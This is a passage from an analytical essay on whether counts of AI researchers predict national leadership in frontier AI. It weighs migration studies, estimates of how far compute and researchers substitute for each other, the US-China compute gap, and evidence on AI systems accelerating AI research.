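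DeepSeek's history offers a weak version of that test. Between the two Hoover studies, its list of authors grew by 60 per cent and their median citations nearly tripled. If those measures predicted performance, the company should have gained on its rivals. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that V4 trailed American models on benchmarks at its April release, and by the end of the year Moonshot AI had overtaken it among open-weight models.

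## What happened when skilled people moved between countries

Migration can sometimes show how much of a company's success comes from its people and how much from their surroundings, which a staff list can't. When a mathematician moves from Bucharest to Boston, the same person is working in new surroundings. But people who choose to move tend to differ from people who stay, so the most useful cases are natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a dismissal law or the fall of a state prompted the move.

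### Medallists who went to America

The best-known estimate does not rely on such an event. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) searched the web for where about 2,200 people who won IMO medals between 1981 and 2000 were working in 2016. Medalists working outside the country they had represented counted as migrants. Output was measured by mathematics papers up to 2017, weighted by citations, and by invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

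Instead of using a natural experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared medallists with equal Olympiad scores, adjusting for home country and contest year. This removes the part of the difference between them that was already visible at 18. If one Bulgarian with 40 points goes to MIT and another with 20 stays in Sofia, the first would probably have published more anywhere, so a plain comparison would overstate the effect of moving to America.

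| Where the medallist worked in 2016 | Cited output, as a multiple of stayers' | Chance of speaking at the Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | 1 | 0.8% |
| United States | 5.2 | about 6% |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | about 1.5% |
| Elsewhere | 3.2 | about 1.8% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe migrants to the United States as four to six times more productive than stayers. The four comes from citations (5.2 times as many, or 4.2 times more) and the six from speaking at the Congress. Migrants to Britain and elsewhere had small advantages at the Congress that chance could explain. The published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), makes the stronger claim that migrants to the United States are up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries. The 2021 figures show a smaller advantage over that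 group. Medallists who moved to America produced about 1.6 times as much cited work as those who moved elsewhere, and were three or four times as likely to speak at the Congress.

Comparing people with equal scores still leaves much room for selection, because scores leave most of the variation in later careers unexplained and two people with the same score can differ greatly in ability, ambition and interest in research. Timing may be a worse problem. Agarwal and colleagues recorded where people worked in 2016 but counted papers from their whole careers, so someone who did excellent work in Paris and then moved to Princeton counts as a productive migrant to America, even though the papers came before the move. They also found current jobs for only 55 per cent of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home, so a medallist who moved to New York, joined a bank and left no trace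 online would count as an unproductive stayer.

These problems all push the estimate up. The 2023 version rules out one simple explanation, that migrants to America become academics more often, because most of the gap is between academics in America and academics who stayed at home. But American universities may still have picked the better academics.

In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 former IMO participants from 76 countries to find out what kept people at home. Among those from developing countries, 66 per cent would have chosen America for a first degree if they could have studied anywhere, and 25 per cent had studied there. Only 11 per cent would have chosen their own country, but 51 per cent had studied there. Among those from richer countries, 21 per cent would have chosen America and 6 per cent had studied there.

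The gap between 66 and 25 per cent overstates what money and visas prevent, because the question also removed admission as an obstacle, and many people who want to attend MIT wouldn't get in. Still, money seems to matter a great deal. Participants chose between an unfunded place at a highly ranked university, such as Stanford, and a funded place at a lower-ranked one. Among those from developing countries, 81 per cent chose the funded place, compared with 54 per cent of all respondents. Asked why they hadn't applied to American universities, 57 per cent of participants from developing countries said tuition or living costs were a very important reason. Only 11 to 15 per cent of respondents said the same of the immigration climate.

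Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if everyone who wanted to study in America did so, each future cohort would produce 42 per cent more research. This assumes that moving causes the whole American advantage. If selection explained most of it, and moving to America doubled a migrant's output while moving elsewhere raised it by half, the gain would be 17 per cent. Both figures are for mathematics papers, so a country could do very well on this measure by attracting outstanding mathematicians and still never train an AI model.

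### Chemists whom the Nazis dismissed

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered public institutions, including universities, to remove their Jewish employees. By 1941 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemists. Twenty-six of the 93 went on to work in the United States, and another 26 in Britain. Nothing happening in American chemistry caused the dismissals, so they are much better evidence of how migration affects a field than the medallists are.

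Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into the patent office's technology classes. In 60 classes at least one émigré held a patent, and in 106 others only chemists who had not moved to America did. They counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own. The average number of patents per class each year rose from 149 before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, and from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patents and agreements between firms to share patents, they estimated the effect at 75 extra patents per class each year, or 31 per cent.

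The émigrés might have joined fields that were about to boom anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have chosen a speciality with post-war America in mind. This instrumental variable method gave a larger effect of 71 per cent. They suggest that the first figure is too low because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, for looking too Jewish. The estimates become less precise after allowing for each class's earlier trend, so the size of the effect is less certain than the range of 31 to 71 per cent implies.

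The effect is also too large to attribute easily to 26 people. Seventy-five patents a year in each of 60 classes is 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per émigré, although some patents count in several classes. Moser and colleagues suspect that the professors were the visible part of a larger movement, and they identified 34 younger German chemists who also went to America. The figure probably reflects the effect of a whole community of chemists.

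The increase in patenting came from newcomers. American inventors already working in the émigrés' fields did not patent more, and became slightly less likely to patent again. After the dismissals, each émigré class drew 58 more new American inventors a year than the comparison classes, a rise of 35 per cent, and three quarters of these inventors had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents between them before 1933 and later received 568. The gap between the two sets of classes did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s.

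German research suffered at the same time. Fabian Waldinger found that departments that dismissed scientists had a large and lasting fall in research output, mainly because they hired weaker scientists afterwards.

This is good evidence that refugees can change what a country invents. It is harder to say whether the same happens in AI, because patents record chemistry unusually well. Moser and colleagues left out the émigré physicists, some of whom helped build the atomic bomb, because they rarely patented their work and governments classified much of it. Frontier AI laboratories also keep their most valuable methods secret, so a similar study would miss much of what migrants contributed there.

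### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

For most of the Soviet period, the state opened scientists' letters and restricted foreign travel and publication. Soviet and Western mathematics grew apart. In the late 1980s, Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their specialities with Soviet competition in mind. After the collapse, 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

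Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how closely each of 29,392 American mathematicians' earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields. After the Soviet collapse, an American expert in integral equations had many new colleagues and rivals, while a statistician had almost none. If the émigrés had mainly brought new ideas, the integral equations expert should have become more productive relative to the statistician.

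American mathematicians whose work resembled Soviet mathematics published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived. Borjas and Doran estimated that an American whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work was unrelated to it, a loss of about a third of the average American's 6.8 papers. Few people overlapped that completely. The quarter of Americans whose work was closest to Soviet mathematics published 4,015 papers a year from 1992 to 1999, 21 per cent fewer than their earlier records predicted. Many moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing.

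The émigrés were exceptionally productive, averaging 27 papers each after 1992, and their papers roughly made up for the drop in the Americans' output. Based on their past output, the Americans would have published 9,482 papers a year in the 1990s. Americans and émigrés together published 9,245, a difference that could be due to chance. The United States gained hundreds of excellent mathematicians without publishing noticeably more papers than expected.

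Borjas and Doran argue that this happened because the number of research jobs barely changed. Departments that train doctoral students had 6,008 full-time posts for mathematicians with doctorates in 1990 and only 6,147 in 1994, so an émigré who got one usually kept somebody else out. Competition for space in journals can't fully explain the losses, because it affected mathematicians everywhere, yet among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those that took in more Soviet talent relative to their size tended to see larger losses among their own specialists.

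Papers and citations don't measure what the displaced Americans did next. Some went to Wall Street, and a mathematician who left a university for a software company might have contributed more to American technology there than by proving another dozen theorems. That possibility matters for AI because most of the strongest work in the field happens in companies, but Borjas and Doran's data can't show whether it happened.

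Established specialists did not benefit in either American episode. Chemistry grew because new people could enter and find work, while mathematics did not, because departments had few posts. AI companies have been hiring quickly, so they look more like the chemical industry. But if researchers must share a fixed supply of computing power, new arrivals may crowd out their colleagues, as the Soviet mathematicians did.

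### Scientists who returned to China

In *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation* (2026), Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou studied Chinese scientists who returned to China. According to SCCEI's summary of the working paper, the data cover more than 600,000 papers published from 2003 to 2022 in highly selective chemistry, physics, life-science and general science journals. Ru and colleagues identified Chinese scientists by their names and counted as returnees those whose employer changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. They counted 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

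Working with a returnee might help a local scientist simply by providing foreign contacts, so for their comparison Ru and colleagues used scientists who already had co-authors outside China before they first wrote a paper with a returnee. The citation-based quality of these scientists' work rose about 8 per cent in the year of that paper and about 15 per cent within three years. People probably choose collaborators who are already doing well, so some of this may be selection, but the later growth suggests that the returnees taught the local scientists something or introduced them to useful people.

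A second result is more surprising and less convincing. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17 per cent rise in the quality of work by local scientists who had never collaborated with a returnee or anyone abroad. If that effect compounded with each arrival, ten returnees would make the local scientists' work nearly five times as good. A likelier explanation for much of the rise is that universities with new funding hire returnees and buy better equipment in the same few years. Ru and colleagues adjusted for how strong each institution already was, but that doesn't fully account for institutions that were improving fast.

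Returning helped scientists' own work in some fields but not in others. Chemists who returned outperformed similarly qualified colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. Physicists who returned did slightly better than the Chinese scientists who had stayed but worse than the non-Chinese ones. So the advantage of working in America has disappeared in at least one field.

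Better funding is part of the reason scientists publish more after returning home. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports on a *Science* study of the Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruits early-career scientists back to China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that recruits went on to publish more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, and they attributed the gain to larger grants and bigger research teams.

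Most of China's elite scientists have spent their whole careers in the country, and the number with foreign training is falling (Udesky, 2026, *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad*). DeepSeek's staff fit that description. Ru and colleagues' data don't cover computer science, so it's unclear whether AI researchers who return would do as well as the chemists or as badly as the life scientists.

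### Pressure on Chinese scientists in America

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of university scientists with Chinese connections. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries into grant holders' links with China. The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Most of the scientists stayed where they were while the conditions around them changed, so the episode offers another way to test how much place matters.

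Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared two groups of scientists in America. The first was 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The second was 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from countries other than China. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second.

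People of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of those in it who stopped publishing. By a rough calculation, 9 per cent of them stopped, compared with 6 or 7 per cent of the rest of the group. Some scientists protected themselves by changing subject. Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2021 before dropping the case, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. On average, those who changed subject lost no more federal money than the comparison group, but the change did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers.

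The pandemic complicates these results because it closed laboratories and borders in China just when the scientists who relied on Chinese partners began to fall behind. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using data only up to 2019. It compares scientists in America who have Chinese names with matched colleagues who don't. After 2016, the output of scientists with Chinese names fell by 2 to 6 per cent, and the rate at which they stopped publishing altogether rose by 7 per cent.

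Students reacted more strongly. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely than others to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The decline began before the China Initiative and included students of Chinese descent who were not from China, so the Initiative can't explain all of it. Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline to a general rise in hostility.

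Two other studies of collaboration used narrower comparison groups. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, followed more than 113,000 scientists and found that after the NIH investigations those with collaborators in China fell behind those with collaborators elsewhere. The loss in citations was about 10 per cent, according to ABC 17 News. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the Initiative also hurt researchers in China, reducing yearly citations by 6 per cent for those who had worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans.

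Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin professors at American universities and found widespread anxiety, which led some to consider moving away or to stop applying for federal grants. The survey doesn't show how many will leave. Of the 100 leading AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced through the same years, 87 stayed at American institutions.

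The evidence closest to AI is the least conclusive. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and finds that about half took up their first post since 2018. It treats this as a sign that older professors have been driven out. But their cumulative number had been growing by about 10 per cent a year since 2000, a rate at which it would double in just over seven years. About half would therefore have started since 2018 even if nobody had left. The count also covers only current professors, so it excludes those who left.

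These studies have another gap when applied to frontier AI. Li and colleagues treat three years without a paper as leaving research, so they would count a computer scientist who joined OpenAI and stopped publishing as a loss to American science. Companies also depend much less on federal grants than universities do. The fall in doctoral students may eventually matter more to them, because it leaves them fewer people to hire.

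### The same person in different places

Across these episodes, money, colleagues and the number of open posts changed how much people of similar ability produced. The effects ranged from a few per cent for scientists under suspicion in America to several-fold for medallists who moved there, though selection probably inflates the largest figures. Even a modest effect can change a national ranking based on headcounts. In 2025, China had 41 per cent of NeurIPS authors and the United States had 34 per cent. If conditions in America made the same researcher about a fifth more productive, the two countries would produce about the same amount. If conditions in China were better, as they seem to be for returning chemists, China's lead in output would be larger than its lead in headcount.

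These studies measure papers, patents and citations. None follows people between AI laboratories or measures the models they built. One person or a small team can produce a paper or patent with a salary, a few colleagues and perhaps some equipment, but a frontier model also needs an enormous amount of compute. No migration episode shows how much a gifted researcher could do without that compute.

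## Researchers and computing power: how far one replaces the other

The main rival to the talent explanation is that compute, and the money to buy it, decides who builds the best models. Supporters of this view accept that good researchers matter, but they think a company with enough chips and money can hire them from anywhere, while a company without enough chips can't make up for that by hiring.

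The current standings in frontier AI fit this view better than they fit the talent counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The United States leads in compute and revenue, as it does in the model rankings, while China leads in the 2025 count of conference authors.

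A match across only two countries is weak evidence for any measure, though, and compute is a poor predictor of which laboratories lead within the United States. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but made none of the four highest-scoring models. A leading laboratory evidently needs both people and chips, so how well talent predicts leadership depends on how much having more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

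### A formula for the trade-off

Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute, L is the number of researchers, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is easier to interpret. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory minimising the cost of a given output will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. A σ near zero describes inputs like buses and drivers, where an extra driver is no use without another bus. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is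 above 1.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a hypothetical country A has 1 unit each of compute and researchers. A's output is then 1 whatever the value of σ. Hypothetical country B has 1.2 units of researchers but only 0.2 units of compute. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and B's output is 1/(0.5/0.2 + 0.5/1.2), or about 0.34. If σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use the function it approaches, K^α × L^(1−α), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. B's output is then the square root of 0.2 × 1.2, or about 0.49.

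| Elasticity σ | B's output | With twice the researchers | With twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If σ is 2, B can catch up with A by doubling its researchers, even with only a fifth of A's compute. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling adds almost nothing, and B's output would stay below 0.40 however many researchers it hired. Doubling its compute instead would raise its output to 0.60. Someone who expects talent counts to predict AI leadership is therefore assuming that σ is well above 1 or that the rivals have similar amounts of compute.

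The weight α also matters. If compute's weight is 0.75, B's output falls to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.37 at the three values of σ, so B is far behind even when the inputs are good substitutes.

### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose its mix of compute and staff to keep costs down, which let them estimate σ from how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the rental price of chips. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

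Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As frontier models grow, experiments may have to grow with them to reveal anything about the next model. In that case, the relevant quantity is research compute divided by the compute that trains the laboratory's main models. An hour on a chip became cheaper over the decade, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. The laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as firms do when they can't replace an input. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

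The two estimates lie at opposite ends of the range in the example, and which one is right depends on how much a researcher can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicts results at full scale, a clever team with few chips can do a lot. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which estimate is right.

Their data can't settle it either. They had 27 yearly observations, and no figures for research compute in most of them. They therefore assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate contains almost no information about what laboratories did when that number changed. The second estimate also explains 98 per cent of the variation in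 the data, but much of that fit is arithmetic, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The headcounts include sales and product staff. I would not put much weight on either estimate.

### Whether better methods need compute

A country short of chips might still get ahead by inventing methods that need fewer of them. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it has greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If talented researchers can find such methods with little compute, talent can partly replace chips.

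*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small models and increasingly more in larger ones. Two of these could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. The first was the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM and now underlies nearly all language models. The second was the Chinchilla rule, which changed how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. On this account, methods seemed to improve steadily because compute budgets grew steadily, by a factor of about 4.1 a year. A laboratory with little compute would gain less from knowing these methods and might never notice that they worked. The estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments to the scale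 of real models, so the exact share of progress due to these two innovations is uncertain.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) points the other way. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. A similar share could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

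Both findings can be true, because Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by importance. If two discoveries out of dozens produced most of the gains, a laboratory could make half of all the discoveries and still miss those two. Among the innovations that took significant computing power, the amount required also doubled every year. And because Barnett's list comes from two published models, it leaves out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. Still, the result is good evidence that a skilled team with modest hardware can contribute. Published methods are also free to copy, whoever paid for the original experiments.

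### The compute gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the American advantage in total compute range from about seven to one (Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, 2026) to about nine to one (Parrack, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). If B has a ninth of A's compute in the earlier example, B's output drops to 0.20, 0.37 or 0.51, depending on σ.

China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site probably holds about 113,000 working Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a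 plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger on the central estimate, and eight times as much at the top of the range.

Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

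Chinese laboratories also use smuggled chips and rent chips located abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Renting chips abroad matters even more. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"; ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that remote access gave Chinese users the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about half the number China itself had at the end of 2025, so counting only the chips in China overstates the shortage.

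Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in compute would suggest. If training budgets grow 4.1 times a year, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute is about 17 months behind. Parrack puts the advantage of one leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 times, which would amount to 11 months. The best Chinese models trail by three to ten months. Good staff are one likely reason Chinese laboratories do better than this simple calculation predicts, and DeepSeek's largely home-trained team is the obvious example. But published research, rented chips and copying from American models would also narrow the gap, and nobody has separated their effects from that of staff quality.

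Compute also attracts researchers. Wang observes that Chinese researchers move to America for higher pay and much more compute, so the number of researchers in a country partly depends on how many chips it has. A simple correlation between talent and leading models would therefore include some of the effect of compute.

### What Chinese laboratories say about chips

Leaders of Chinese laboratories mostly describe chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said American companies could spend huge amounts of compute on research, while his own team used most of its supply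 to serve customers. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes how the country's technology leaders more widely lowered their expectations that month.

These witnesses are well informed, but they have reasons to blame chips. A shortage gives them an excuse for disappointing models and a stronger case for state money. More optimistic claims also need checking. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, one of several claims that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can already train very large models, though perhaps more slowly or at greater cost than Nvidia's.

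American policy is now testing how much Chinese laboratories depend on foreign compute. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that Washington and the American laboratories moved in the same month against smuggling and against distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He expects the American lead, now three to six months, to grow to nine.

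Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The forecast is informative because it compares the same staff with and without foreign compute, which the staff lists couldn't do.

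We can't infer σ from Moonshot's forecast, however. Suppose compute and researchers have equal weights and Moonshot's research slows to half its speed. Its compute must have fallen to a third of its previous level if σ is 0.5, to a quarter if σ is 1, and to about a sixth if σ is 2. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much of its compute Moonshot rents abroad. Its rivals will also face the rule, and a licence requirement may not cut off all access. Moonshot's release dates in 2027 will be better evidence than its forecast.

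### When AI does the research

All of this counts only human researchers, but AI systems now do part of the work, and they run on compute. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as H + AK/c, where H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Suppose one country has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run 9,000 AI researchers, while another has 1,200 human researchers and enough compute to run 1,000. The first has more than four times as much research labour, 10,000 researchers against 2,200, although the second has a fifth more people.

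The example assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a person can. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that assumption by measuring how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems and had a separate, fixed AI agent write all the code, so that programming skill would not affect the results. Each run ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

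Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the baseline, but by an unclear margin. The baseline is also only the best of about three experts per problem, not the best in the world. Since December 2025, this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results, which doubled only every 14.6 months.

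The testing organisation METR has found similar gains. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older model's users achieved in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long skilled people take, doubles about every 3.6 months.

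METR studied Anthropic and found that its models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR discloses the removal in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

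Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must work to double overall AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Better models come from both bigger training runs and better methods, so if growth in compute stays the same, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra used the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, in which output rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the present figure may be nearer ten, because each new discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

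Her calculation would fail if compute and labour were strong complements. With σ at 0.5, equal weights and fixed compute, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so methods could not improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR's central estimate is right, either σ is closer to 1 than to 0.5, or AI also gets more out of each experiment, as TasteVal suggests. A tight compute bottleneck remains possible if the acceleration is only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range.

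### Whether people still direct the work

Defenders of the talent explanation can reply that AI carries out research while skilled people decide what is worth doing, and the evidence for this is fairly good. TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose good ones. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models agreed with experienced researchers' preferences about 60 per cent of the time. Other human researchers agreed 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would score 50.

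The same weakness appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. Training may explain this, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct code or a correct proof, but not for a research direction that proves fruitful two years later.

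Tasks that people must still do can hold back the rest. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this point about laboratories that report enormous increases in code. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half instant, they can at most double their output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this idea into a model in which every research task needs the others and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. In that model, human talent stays valuable until the share is close to zero. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as a separate bottleneck from shortages of people, inference compute, and training compute.

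The reply is a better argument for the importance of talent than for the importance of national talent counts. Choosing research directions may take a few hundred excellent people at each laboratory, and both China and the United States have far more than that. A laboratory that can hire those few hundred from anywhere gains little from another 10,000 conference authors in the same country.

If Chinese laboratories had to rely on their own models, the AI systems doing their research would also be weaker. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, does about half as well as the leading model on scientific research tasks. American companies sell their best public models widely, but they can keep stronger ones for their own research. Each improvement in those stronger models makes the chips the companies already have more valuable.

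## What the evidence implies for immigration and education policy

Even if a laboratory needs only a few hundred people to choose its research directions, governments influence whether those people get trained and whether they can live nearby. A visa rule or school reform changes who leads in AI only if it affects enough people soon enough and some of them end up doing frontier work. Several of the most contested policies affect few people who go on to do such work.

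### American rules for students

Foreign-trained researchers usually enter American AI as graduate students, so student visa rules affect more future researchers than any other immigration rules. President Trump's Proclamation 10043, issued in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of using civilian research for its armed forces. The ban exempts undergraduates and has no expiry date, and the Biden administration left it in force. The State Department doesn't publish its list of these institutions. In 2021 Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown estimated that the ban would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year across all subjects, so the number in AI must be much smaller.

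Policy towards other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke their visas "aggressively", and three months later Trump said that the country would welcome 600,000 of them. Chinese enrolment peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy. It had fallen to about 266,000 by 2024–25, partly because of the pandemic and improvements in Chinese universities.

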